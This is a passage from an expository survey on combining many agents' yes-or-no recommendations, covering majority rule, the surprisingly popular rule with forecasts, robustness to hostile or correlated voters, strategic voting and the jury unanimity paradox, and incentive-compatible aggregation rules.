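Guo and Kong's numerical test is closer to the last column. They trained 100 image classifiers, each on 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The classifiers decided whether a picture belonged to one particular class, such as cats. They then added hostile voters who always voted against the majority of the honest ones.

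Majority rule and the trimmed random rule both reached an accuracy of about 96%, compared with about 98% for a single model trained on all the images. Following one randomly chosen classifier without trimming did badly, and got worse as the number of hostile voters grew. When the output was a probability scored by squared error, the optimal rule beat both majority rule and averaging against hostile voters. Against voters who answered at random, averaging was sometimes better because the optimal rule was too cautious.

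The test supports trimming, but it gives no reason to prefer the trimmed rule to a majority vote when accuracy is the goal. Most of the honest classifiers are right on a typical picture, so a limited number of dishonest ones can seldom change the majority vote. The test also lacks the correlations that the rule is meant to guard against.

Hostile agents become more dangerous if agents report probabilities instead of yes or no. Suppose one agent knows the state and the rest know nothing. The informed agent reports 0 or 1 and the others report 1/2. If a single hostile agent reports the opposite extreme, the aggregator sees one 0, one 1 and otherwise only 1/2s in either state. For two honest, conditionally independent agents, the smallest regret was about 0.0225. With one hostile agent it is 0.25, however many honest agents there are.

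## Asking agents for more than yes or no

To rely on majority rule safely, the official must know before the survey that some restriction holds, such as a limit on correlation. A survey can also collect information of this kind, because residents often know something about one another's evidence. A resident who formed her view from the evening news knows that most of her neighbours watched it too. She cannot convey this by answering "Should we impose measures?", but she can use it to answer "How many of the others will say yes?"

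### What a forecast reveals about correlation

Suppose that the residents know the information structure and the official does not. In the running example, if the residents' evidence is independent, a resident who says yes expects any other to say yes with probability 0.58, the rate at which two such residents agree. If everyone has seen the same signal, she expects all of them to say yes. Between these cases her forecast rises steadily with the correlation ρ, averaged over the two states:

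forecast by a resident who says yes = 0.58 + 0.42ρ

An official who knows the prior and the error rates can therefore work out the average correlation from one honest answer. For example, a forecast of 66.4% means the average ρ is 0.2. But the forecast does not show how the correlation differs between the states. In the pattern where three unanimous yeses favour state 0, ρ is −0.43 in state 1 and 1 in state 0. A resident who says yes then forecasts 70%, the same as if ρ were 0.29 in both states.

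### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use forecasts to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Their rule requires no knowledge of the prior or the error rates, and it has four steps:

1. Ask each respondent a yes-or-no question.
2. Ask each respondent what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. Calculate the actual percentage of yeses and the average forecast.
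4. Choose yes if the actual percentage is above the average forecast, and no if it is below.

The chosen answer is "surprisingly popular" because more people gave it than the group expected.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In their model, two thirds of people say yes, and 20 out of 21 would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. The prior probability that it is the capital is 7/12. By Bayes' rule, someone who says yes is 2/3 sure that it is the capital and expects 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 of the others to say yes. Someone who says no is 5/6 sure that it is not and expects 5/7 of the others to say yes. The actual share of yes answers, 67%, is lower than the average forecast of 81%, so the rule chooses no.

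A matching question about Columbia, the capital of South Carolina, shows why votes and confidence are not enough. In this model, two thirds of people say yes if the answer is yes, one sixth say yes if the answer is no, and the prior probability of yes is 1/3.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
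| Average forecast of the yes-share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that, even with infinitely many respondents, any pattern of votes and confidences is compatible with any answer being correct.

The rule works because someone who assigns probability x to state 1 expects a yes-share of xb + (1 − x)a, which lies between a and b. In a large group with conditionally independent signals, the actual share is close to b in state 1 and close to a in state 0, so it is above the average forecast in state 1 and below it in state 0. An official can therefore use the average forecast as the threshold without knowing a and b.

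The forecasts can also help a small group. For example, among eleven of the agents with a = 0.55, b = 0.9 and an even prior, the majority leans towards yes in both states. If they forecast correctly, the rule chooses yes when at least eight of them say yes, and it is right 89.5% of the time, compared with 68% for majority rule and 92% for the best rule when a and b are known.

The proof assumes infinitely many respondents with conditionally independent signals, who know the prior and both possible yes-shares. It also assumes that some of them vote for the wrong answer, since the share of a unanimous correct vote may be no higher than forecast. The rule can still work when some of these assumptions fail. Respondents who find forecasting too hard may just answer 50%, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. In the Philadelphia model, the rule would choose yes only if more than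 46% of respondents did this.

Correlation is a more serious problem. If everyone relies on the same evidence, the rule can at best find the answer that this evidence supports, so misleading evidence limits its accuracy just as it limits a jury's. The rule can also fail on a pattern that the respondents themselves understand. In the earlier example, exactly seven of ten residents say yes in state 1, and either all or none do in state 0, so ten yeses prove that the state is 0. But the average forecast is then 77%, so the rule chooses yes, and it is no more accurate in this example than majority rule.

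### How the rule performs in experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items. They asked students and other volunteers whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, and asked online workers 80 trivia questions. Dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and graduate students judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority rule across all items. On the 290 items for which the researchers also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority rule and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

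Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. The average forecast was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. A forecast near 50% leaves the majority's answer in place unless the vote is close.

The art study shows how the rule corrects a shared bias. Both groups knew that expensive works are rare, so each person leaned towards a low price, and a majority vote counted that common knowledge once per person. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the panel's majority vote had only a 10% chance of doing so. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes required for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

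The choice of questions probably favoured the rule. The capitals test asked about the largest city in every state, which encourages the Philadelphia mistake, and the researchers chose trivia questions so that the majority in a pilot test was wrong on about half of them. A rule that can overturn the majority can improve accuracy more on such questions than on typical ones.

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on future events in three preregistered studies. They compared it with majority rule and with FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts.

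| Events | Respondents | Majority rule | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 US election races | Perfect scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
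| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule works best with knowledgeable respondents, but its advantage among them was only 2.5 football games, 3.5 races and 6.5 basketball games. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule did worse than majority rule (71.8% versus 77.3%). The advantage is smaller than in the capitals test, perhaps because nobody knows the result of a future game in the way that a minority knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

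### Two agents who forecast each other

With two agents, the vote share is too coarse to reveal much. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong) studies a decision maker who hears two agents' recommendations and each agent's forecast of the other's recommendation. The decision maker knows neither the prior nor the error rates, and wants to minimize regret relative to someone who knows the information structure and sees both signals.

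If the correlation can be anything, no rule has a regret below 0.5, with or without forecasts. Always following the first agent achieves 0.5 and is therefore optimal, but this is little reason to favour the first agent, since tossing a coin also achieves 0.5.

The proof uses two information structures that mirror each other. The following version has an even prior and agents who are right 51% of the time.

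| Structure | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | both yes 49%, both no 51% | split 98%, both yes 2% |
| B | split 98%, both no 2% | both yes 51%, both no 49% |

Under either structure, an agent who says yes gives a 51% chance that the other does too, and an agent who says no gives a 49% chance that the other says yes. A decision maker therefore cannot tell from the forecasts which structure holds. But if the agents disagree, the state is 1 under A and 0 under B. A decision maker who knows the structure can be right 99% of the time. If A and B are equally likely, one who doesn't know it can be right at most 51% of the time. The gap is 48 percentage points, and it approaches 50 as the agents' accuracy falls towards 50%.

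Forecasts fail here because they show how often the agents agree on average, but the right guess depends on which state they agree in. Knowing the error rates does not solve the problem. For two residents who are each right 70% of the time, the two structures that are worst for the official also produce identical forecasts, so the smallest regret stays at 0.15.

The forecasts become useful if the decision maker knows that the agents are conditionally independent. Suppose one marketing expert recommends launching a product and gives a 40% chance that her colleague will do the same. The colleague recommends a delay and gives a 20% chance that the first expert will recommend a launch. Pan, Chen and Kong add the two forecasts and choose yes if the sum is at most 1. Here it is 0.6, so the company launches. With two agents this is the surprisingly popular rule, since half the recommendations are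 for a launch, which is more than the average forecast of 30%.

The table gives the smallest regret for deterministic rules, which always respond to the same reports in the same way, and for random rules, which may toss a coin.

| Two conditionally independent agents | Type of rule | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May differ in reliability | Deterministic | 0.5 | 0.333 |
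| May differ in reliability | Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equally reliable | Either | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Equally reliable, and each signal leads to a different recommendation | Deterministic | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Equally reliable, and each signal leads to a different recommendation | Random | 0.172 | 0.167 |

The large gain in the top row comes from cases where one agent knows the state and the other knows almost nothing and always says yes. Without forecasts, a deterministic rule has to favour one side in a split, and the adversary can put the ignorant agent on that side. With forecasts, the rule can identify the informed agent as the better forecaster, because she is certain that her colleague will say yes, while he sees only about a 50% chance that she will. This does not always work, because the adversary can also construct cases where the less informed agent forecasts just as well. Random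 rules do not benefit from forecasts, since tossing a coin after a split already limits the loss from following the wrong agent.

The small gain in the bottom row depends on the two kinds of mistake being equally bad. If a mistake in state 1 is ten times as bad as one in state 0, forecasts reduce the regret from 0.330 to 0.229, in units of the smaller loss. Forecasts may therefore be more useful to the official in an epidemic than the table suggests.

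### From two agents to a large population

Large populations give a more hopeful result. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, show that a decision maker who does not know the information structure can recover the state from people's beliefs and a few forecasts of the average belief. Their main assumption, which they call no aggregate uncertainty, has two parts:

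- **Imperfect information:** no signal ever rules out a state completely.
- **Limited correlation:** for any agent, all but a fixed number of the others have signals that are nearly independent of hers, given the state.

The average belief in a very large population therefore settles on one value in each state. The two values must also differ, and the agents must not all hold the same belief.

The method has a version for yes-or-no recommendations, which needs beliefs and forecasts from only two agents who disagree. Suppose the prior is even and each agent says yes with probability a = 0.4 in state 0 and b = 0.9 in state 1. An agent who says yes assigns state 1 probability 0.69 and expects 75% of the others to say yes. An agent who says no assigns state 1 probability 0.14 and expects 47%. Each forecast equals xb + (1 − x)a, where x is the agent's probability for state 1, so the official,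 who doesn't know a and b beforehand, can solve the two equations for them. If about 90% of a large population says yes, the state is 1, and if about 40% does, it is 0.

The method extends to any finite number of states, while the surprisingly popular rule is guaranteed to work only for two. With more than two, several answers may be more popular than expected. The official would get more direct information by asking agents how many others would say yes in an outbreak, and how many would if there were none. But people find it hard to say what would happen in each state separately, so their answers might be unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for beliefs and average beliefs instead.

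This result is consistent with the negative one for two agents, because limited correlation excludes the structures that cause the problem there. Having many agents would not be enough without that limit. Suppose 100 residents, each right 70% of the time, face one of two structures. Under the first, they all see the same signal in state 0, while in state 1 exactly half say yes 60% of the time and everyone says yes the other 40%. The second is the same with the states and the answers swapped. The forecasts are identical under both, but an even split means state 1 under the first and state 0 under the second. Chen and colleagues say that their assumption would be a poor fit for political questions on which everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources.

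Forecasts can still reveal some of the adversary's choices. With three residents, the adversary's lottery in the regret game mixed two structures. A single yes means state 0 in the first and state 1 in the second. A resident who says yes would forecast 40% under the first and 70% under the second, so the official could tell the structures apart and always be right.

An official who does not know the error rates may also mistake correlation for reliability. If ρ is 0.2 in the running example, solving the two equations gives rates of 0.09 and 0.91 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. An official who knows the rates can use the same forecasts to work out the correlation, and one who knows that the correlation is negligible can use them to work out the rates, but the forecasts are not enough to work out both.

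Chen and colleagues tested their method on 199 participants in Singapore, who judged which of four price ranges each of 20 digital artworks (NFTs) belonged to. The method's answers were off by 1.25 ranges on average, while choosing the range to which participants gave the highest average probability was off by 1.50. On the simpler question of whether a price was in the upper or lower two ranges, the method was right for 12 artworks and the surprisingly popular rule was right for 10. These results support the method only weakly, because it named the exact range for only 5 of the 20 artworks, as many as random guessing would on average, and always naming the second-lowest range would have been off by only 0.85.

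### Questions about other agents' answers

A decision maker could ask agents many questions besides how they expect one another to answer. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) studies how to estimate a number that is the sum of independent pieces of information, each with an average of zero and visible to some group of agents.

Suppose three agents all see a common piece of information worth 4, and each also sees a private piece, worth 1, −2 and 3 respectively. The true total is 6. Each agent's best estimate is the sum of what she sees, so they report 5, 2 and 7. These reports add up to 14, which counts the common piece three times, and their average is 4.67. The decision maker now asks one agent to predict another's estimate. Her best prediction is 4, because she expects the other's private piece to be zero on average. The decision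 maker subtracts 4 from each report to get the private pieces, then adds them to the common piece to get 6.

The paper allows any question for which some payment formula makes an honest answer the agent's best choice. The formula may compare an answer with the true number or with answers to other questions, as long as the comparisons never form a loop. One can ask for an agent's estimate, her forecast of another agent's estimate, or her forecast of a third agent's forecast. One can also ask what she would add to the answers already given. In the example, such questions would give 5, then −2, then 3, which add up to 6. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one question of this kind per agent always recovers the true total in their model.

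The paper measures error by the worst-case share of the number's variance that the estimate leaves unexplained. With n agents and d < n questions, the best achievable error is 1 − d/n, so each question reduces the error by 1/n. Ten questions among 100 agents leave an error of 90%.

The decision maker can also limit the difficulty of the questions instead of their number. Let d be the greatest number of agents whose beliefs a question may involve, and also the longest chain of reasoning it may require. For rules that combine the answers linearly, the error with 101 agents is 96% if d = 1, 86% if d = 2 and 71% if d = 3, however many questions the decision maker asks. At first, each increase in d therefore reduces the error by more than the one before. The error approaches zero only if d grows faster than the square root of the number of agents. That square root is about 10 here, and few people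 could reason reliably about a chain of ten other people's expectations.

These results apply to numerical estimates in a model where overlapping evidence is the only source of dependence. Subtraction can't correct a yes or no in the same way, so the results do not give the official in the survey a comparable guarantee.

### What the extra questions cost

Extra questions take time. The online workers in the trivia study needed an average of 17 seconds to answer a question, state their confidence and forecast the others' answers. In the digital art experiment, each participant gave 80 probabilities for ten artworks. Participants in the basketball study complained that predicting a full week of games took too long, so Rutchick and colleagues began sending half a week at a time. If the same agents answer many questions, the official may not need forecasts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines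 answers from language models and estimates the dependence between the models from their answers to many questions.

Agents may also misjudge one another. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants thought that other people's guesses were right 56.2% of the time under low incentives and 62.0% under high ones, when the true figures were 62.9% and 68.9%. Underestimating others' accuracy in this way would do little harm in the running example, because it moves every forecast towards 50%. Forecasts that err in the same direction are more harmful. In state 1, the residents' average forecast should be 53% and the actual yes-share 70%. If residents overestimate the yes-share by more than 17 percentage points on average, the surprisingly popular rule chooses no, although majority rule would have been right.

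Chen and colleagues prove that their method tolerates individual mistakes that average out, as well as a limited shared bias. The method still works if the average errors about the two states add up to less than the true gap between the average beliefs in those states. In the running example, the average belief is 0.58 in state 1 and 0.42 in state 0. The gap is 0.16, so the method tolerates an average error of just under 8 percentage points about each state.

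Forecasts also give dishonest respondents a way to influence the result. Suppose the state is 0 and 30 of 100 residents say yes. With honest forecasts, the average forecast is 47%, so the rule correctly chooses no. If the 30 who said yes all forecast 0% instead, the average falls to 29.4%, below the actual 30%, so the rule chooses yes. Under majority rule, those 30 could not have changed the result.

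Paying for accurate forecasts discourages this, and the official can pay immediately because the survey reveals the actual share. The payment must be worth more to respondents than their stake in the decision. Paying for honest recommendations is harder when nobody ever learns the state. Prelec and colleagues suggest the "Bayesian truth serum", which also rewards each answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. In the Philadelphia model, a no would score about ln(33/19) = 0.56 and a yes about ln(67/81) = −0.19. Chen and colleagues instead propose paying people according to how well their beliefs match the state that the method recovers. This works only if the method finds the true state. If hidden correlation leads it to the wrong one, the payments reward beliefs that favour that state.

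## Agents who choose their recommendations strategically

A respondent who manipulates her forecast usually wants a different decision from the official, but agents who share the official's aim may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose every resident wants the guess to be right, knows the aggregation rule, and gives whichever answer makes a right guess more likely. Under majority rule, a resident may then vote against her own evidence.

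### When a vote matters

An agent's recommendation changes the decision only if it is *pivotal*, meaning that the other recommendations leave the outcome to her. She should therefore choose it as if it were pivotal, even though she cannot know this in advance. From that assumption she can infer something about what the others recommended, and therefore about the state.

Suppose three agents vote by majority rule, with a = 0.4, b = 0.9 and an even prior, and two of them vote truthfully. The third agent's vote matters only if the other two split. A split has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in state 1 and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 in state 0, so it multiplies the odds of state 1 by 0.375. If her own signal is yes, the odds are 0.375 × 2.25 = 0.84, so state 0 is more likely and she should vote no. She should also vote no after a no signal, so her best strategy is to ignore her signal. The group then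 guesses 1 only if both of the others say yes, and its accuracy rises from 81% to 82.5%. The other two have no reason to change their votes, so the three strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own strategy.

Now suppose the official guesses 1 only if all three say yes, which is the best rule here when votes are truthful. The third agent is pivotal only if the other two say yes, which multiplies the odds by 2.25² = 5.06. If her signal is no, the odds are 5.06/6 = 0.84, so she votes no, and if it is yes, they are 11.4, so she votes yes. Truthful voting is therefore an equilibrium.

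The odds of 0.84 occur under both rules because they describe the same evidence, two yeses and one no. The argument works for any number of agents with conditionally independent signals. If the rule requires k yeses, a pivotal agent knows that exactly k − 1 of the others said yes. Truthful voting is best for her if k yeses in total favour state 1 and k − 1 favour state 0, and the same condition makes k the best threshold. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) established this link between truthful voting and the choice of rule in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. They also showed that truthful voting, which Condorcet's theorem assumes, is often not an equilibrium, even when all the voters want the same thing.

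The problem can be much worse in larger groups, because a tie among many voters is strong evidence. The residents in the earlier example have a prior of 0.7, and their evidence moves them to 0.3 or 0.8. If eleven of them vote by majority rule, a resident is pivotal when the other ten split evenly. That happens 24% of the time in state 0 and less than 0.1% of the time in state 1. A resident with a yes signal is 80% sure of state 1, but if she also takes into account that she is pivotal, the odds are about 80 to 1 in favour of state 0.

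### Why strategic voting can help the group

When everyone wants the right guess, insincere votes need not be bad for the group. McLennan proved in 1998 that the best strategies for such a group are always an equilibrium. If one agent could make a right guess more likely by changing her strategy, the original strategies would not have been the best. The result also holds if all agents must use the same strategy. If one agent could gain by switching, the group could gain by having every agent switch with a tiny probability, since two agents would then very rarely switch at once.

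Strategic voting can therefore make up for a badly chosen rule. With a = 0.55 and b = 0.9, majority rule is right only about 58% of the time when 101 agents vote truthfully. If each agent with a yes signal instead votes yes only 70% of the time, the yes-rates fall to 0.385 and 0.63, which lie on either side of 1/2, and the majority is right about 99% of the time. By McLennan's theorem, some equilibrium is at least as accurate as this strategy.

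His argument does not require independence, so it also covers the worst pattern for majority rule, in which the majority of the eleven residents is wrong by one vote 55% of the time. If a single resident who knows this always votes against her signal, she corrects the result whenever she would have been in the wrong majority, and accuracy rises from 45% to 75%. Eleven agents can guarantee 70% accuracy under any correlation by agreeing that five will always say yes, five will always say no, and the last will vote truthfully. The best equilibrium under majority rule is therefore never worse than the random dictator's guarantee. Majority rule's low guarantee applies only when agents vote truthfully or fail to coordinate.

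However, to coordinate on the best strategies, the agents need to know the correlation, which the official does not know, and agree on who does what. Majority rule also has useless equilibria. If all eleven residents always say no, one resident alone cannot change the result by voting differently, and with an even prior the group is right half the time.

### The unanimity paradox

Requiring a unanimous verdict protects innocent defendants if jurors vote truthfully, because an innocent person is then convicted only if every juror is mistaken. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that strategic jurors can undo this protection. Their later survey, *Elections, Information Aggregation, and Strategic Voting* (1999), gives an example with three jurors whose signals are each right 80% of the time. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each juror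 wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above 0.7. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if the other two vote to convict. If they vote truthfully, a juror with an innocent signal should assume that two of the three signals point to guilt. The probability of guilt is then 0.8, so she should vote to convict.

If every juror did this, though, votes to convict would contain no information. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer study, jurors with a guilty signal always vote to convict and jurors with an innocent signal do so with some probability x. This probability has to leave them indifferent when they are pivotal:

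((p + (1 − p)x) / ((1 − p) + px))ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p)/p = t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of jurors, p is the reliability of a signal, and t is the probability of guilt above which jurors want to convict. The first factor is the evidence from the other n − 1 votes to convict, and the second is the evidence from the juror's own innocent signal. The table applies the model to twelve jurors with p = 0.8 and t = 0.9.

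| Votes needed to convict | Jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | never | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 2% of the time | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 12 | 58% of the time | 0.7% | 65% |
| 12, if all vote truthfully | never | almost none | 93% |

Unanimity leads to more errors of both kinds than a simple majority of seven. As the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises towards 0.8% and the share of guilty defendants acquitted approaches 70%, whereas under majority rule both go to zero. The survey also notes that requiring only one vote to convict produces the fewest wrongful convictions. Under that rule, a juror with a guilty signal is pivotal when nobody else votes to convict, so she has only her own signal to go on. That signal makes her 80% sure of guilt, below the 90% she needs to convict, so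 nobody ever votes to convict.

Wrongful convictions in the table are rare under every rule, and the larger drawback of unanimity is that it acquits so many guilty people. The model also leaves out two features of real trials: jurors talk before they vote, and a divided jury may lead to a new trial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds each feature in turn and gives conditions under which truthful voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

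Retrials help because a juror is then pivotal in two situations, when all the others vote to convict and when all the others vote to acquit, so being pivotal is no longer strong evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer reply that retrials waste information, since a single jury with as many members as retrials use on average would make fewer errors by majority vote. This holds for juries of twelve whose members are each right 80% of the time, which would go through about 175 jurors per verdict on average, but not for very small juries. With retrials, juries of three such members use 5.8 jurors per verdict on average and err 1.5% of the time, while a single jury of seven errs 3.3% of the time under majority rule.

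Discussion helps if the jurors want similar things, because once they have shared their signals, they all prefer the same verdict and the voting rule hardly matters. If their preferences differ a lot, a juror who is reluctant to convict may hide a guilty signal. The paradox also depends on the kind of evidence. Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let signals vary continuously in strength and find that unanimity is biased towards convicting the innocent only under a certain condition.

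### Do people vote this way?

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people had to decide between two states, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Each person saw a signal that was right 70% of the time. The experiment varied group size, whether conviction required a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could deliberate before voting. The table gives the results for unanimity without deliberation. The predictions come from the equation above with p = 0.7 and t = 0.5.

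| | Groups of three | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to convict after an innocent signal, predicted | 31% | 65% |
| Votes to convict after an innocent signal, observed | 36% | 48% |
| Innocent convicted, predicted | 14% | 19% |
| Innocent convicted, calculated from the observed votes | 17% | 7% |

The last row assumes that everyone with a guilty signal voted to convict. Many participants voted against their signals, and more of them did so in the larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the paradox depends on how often they do so. In a group of six, a conviction needs all six votes, so a rate of 48% instead of 65% cuts wrongful convictions by almost two thirds. The paper accordingly finds that the theory explains individual votes well but group decisions less well.

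Feddersen and Pesendorfer's survey describes the laboratory data as consistent with people choosing the best vote given what others do, but making random errors. It also reports that deliberation reduced strategic voting without eliminating it. The participants knew exactly how reliable the signals were and could learn from repeated rounds. Residents who answer a survey once, without knowing how the official will use their answers, have much less opportunity to reason strategically.

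### Rules that reward the truth

Under the random dictator rule, a resident's answer matters only if the official draws her slip. The chance of this is 1/n whatever anyone answers, so being drawn tells her nothing about the state. If her slip is drawn, her answer alone determines the guess, so her best answer is the one her own evidence supports. Truthful reporting is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other agents do. Arieli and colleagues present this as an advantage of the rule in addition to its guarantee. The agents don't need to know how their information is correlated, or whether the others are truthful, careless or hostile.

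*Committee Decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) makes the same observation for committee members who consider one mistake worse than the other. These members report the decision they would make alone, which does not always match their signal. If a juror thinks a wrongful conviction is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and her signal is only 60% reliable, she would acquit on either signal, so her honest vote under the random dictator rule is always to acquit.

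The random dictator rule gives agents an incentive to be truthful, but it discards most of the information in a large group with independent signals. In *An Incentive-Compatible Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Laslier and Weibull (2013) prove that truthful voting is the only equilibrium under a slightly randomised majority rule, and that the probability of a mistake still goes to zero as the group grows. They assume that signals are conditionally independent and right more than half the time in each state.

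The simplest rule of this type follows one randomly drawn vote with probability ε and the majority otherwise. An agent with a yes signal gains from voting truthfully when her vote is drawn, but may lose from it when she is pivotal under majority rule. The table gives the smallest ε that makes truthful voting an equilibrium for agents with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9.

| Agents | 3 | 11 | 101 | 301 | 1,001 |
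|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ε | 15% | 63% | 46% | 2.4% | 0.000003% |

With a thousand agents, the official almost never has to use the random vote, because the chance of a tie falls exponentially with the number of agents, n, while each agent's chance of being drawn falls only as 1/n. Randomising reduces accuracy much more in small groups. With three agents, the randomised rule is right 80% of the time, less often than the insincere equilibrium under plain majority rule. In the running example, if the number of residents is odd and their evidence is independent, truthful voting is already an equilibrium under majority rule, so the official can mix majority rule and the random vote in any proportion.

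Laslier and Weibull show that if committee members even slightly prefer to vote as they believe, truthful voting is the only equilibrium under majority rule in a large enough committee. The gain from an insincere vote is tiny when ties are rare, so even a slight preference for honesty outweighs it. Members who care about their reputation also vote truthfully if the committee later publishes the votes and everyone learns the true state.

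### Agents who want different decisions

Some residents may want measures whether or not illness is rising, and others may oppose them either way. Under the random dictator rule, it is still best for them to say what they want, but their answers then give no evidence about whether illness is rising. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) considers a vote among people who always favour a proposal, people who always oppose it, and *contingent* voters, who favour it only in state 1. The aim is to choose what most voters would want if they knew the state.

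Their method adapts the surprisingly popular rule. Each voter says which group she belongs to, and contingent voters also report their signals and forecast the share of yeses. The method counts constant supporters as saying yes and forecasting 0%, and constant opponents as saying no and forecasting 100%. If either group is a majority, the method chooses the outcome that group prefers. Otherwise, the proposal passes if the share of yeses is above the median forecast.

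Suppose that 30% of residents always want measures, 10% never do, and the other 60% are contingent voters with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9. If illness is not rising (state 0), 70% of residents would oppose measures, but 54% say yes (the 30% plus 40% of the contingent voters), so a simple majority vote imposes them. A contingent voter forecasts 58% yeses after a no signal and 75% after a yes signal. In state 0, the 54% share of yeses is below the median forecast of 58%, so the method correctly rejects the measures. In state 1, the share of yeses is 84%, above the median forecast of 75%, so the method imposes them.

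The median protects the method against manipulation. A constant supporter wants to raise the share of yeses and lower the median forecast, but the method already assigns her the most favourable value for each. Contingent voters get the decision they want almost every time, so they have no reason to lie. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that in a large population no coalition of any size can gain more than a negligible amount by misreporting.

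The result requires everyone to know the sizes of the three groups. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that without this knowledge, no method can be both resistant to coalitions and reliably right. Their bound on the error is also loose, and in this example it guarantees 95% accuracy only with about 5,400 residents.

*Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) returns to ordinary majority voting and considers a sharper conflict, where a minority wants the opposite of what the majority wants in each state. Its example is a vote on an economic policy that may raise or lower inflation, where one party wants higher inflation and the other wants lower. Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time, that 60% of voters want yes in state 1 and no in state 0, and that everyone votes for the outcome she would prefer if her signal were right.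 In state 1, the yes-share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. If members of the minority agree always to vote no, each of them removes 0.3 of a yes vote on average in that state. A coalition of more than about 13% of all voters can therefore bring the yes-share below 50% and defeat the majority. The coalition gains because the minority would otherwise lose in both states, and now it loses only in state 0. If the majority were larger than five sevenths of the voters, even the whole minority could not do this.

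Voters can choose better strategies than following their signals, and Han and colleagues calculate the largest coalition that an equilibrium favouring the majority can withstand. This limit is constant while the majority is large, then falls as the majority shrinks, first linearly and then along a curve. It stays above zero even when the majority is barely more than half, so a slim majority can still get the outcome it prefers if the minority can coordinate only in small groups. The analysis ignores gains that vanish as the population grows, so it leaves out the reasoning about being pivotal that leads individual voters to vote insincerely.

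### Buying honesty with small distortions

An official could also reward honest advice with influence over the decision. In *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite (2008) describe a commander who must decide whether to attack and whose field officers may exaggerate the enemy's strength to avoid fighting. He asks each officer whether the enemy is strong or weak and which action the officer prefers. With probability 1 − ε he follows the majority's assessment. Otherwise he picks one officer at random and takes that officer's preferred action if the officer's assessment matches the majority's, or a random action if it doesn't. He doesn't need to pay the officers or know their preferences in advance.

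The check works because signals about the same state tend to agree. Suppose that 101 residents with independent evidence are each right 70% of the time, and that one whose evidence points to no wants measures anyway. Her saying yes instead of no would change the majority's decision about 13 times in a million. If the official picks her for the check, an honest no agrees with the majority 70% of the time and a false yes only 30% of the time. Honesty is better for her than lying if ε is above about 0.7%. With eleven residents, her lie would change the decision 10% of the time, and ε would have to be above about 88%.

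Gerardi and colleagues prove in general that the necessary distortion goes to zero as the number of agents grows, even if each agent's information is poor. This happens because one agent's influence on the decision maker's beliefs shrinks faster than 1/n, so the total reward needed for n agents shrinks too. The method resists manipulation by small groups, but it has equilibria in which agents lie. For example, if all the residents agreed to report the opposite of their signals, each would pass the check by lying.

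## Recommendations given in sequence, and herding

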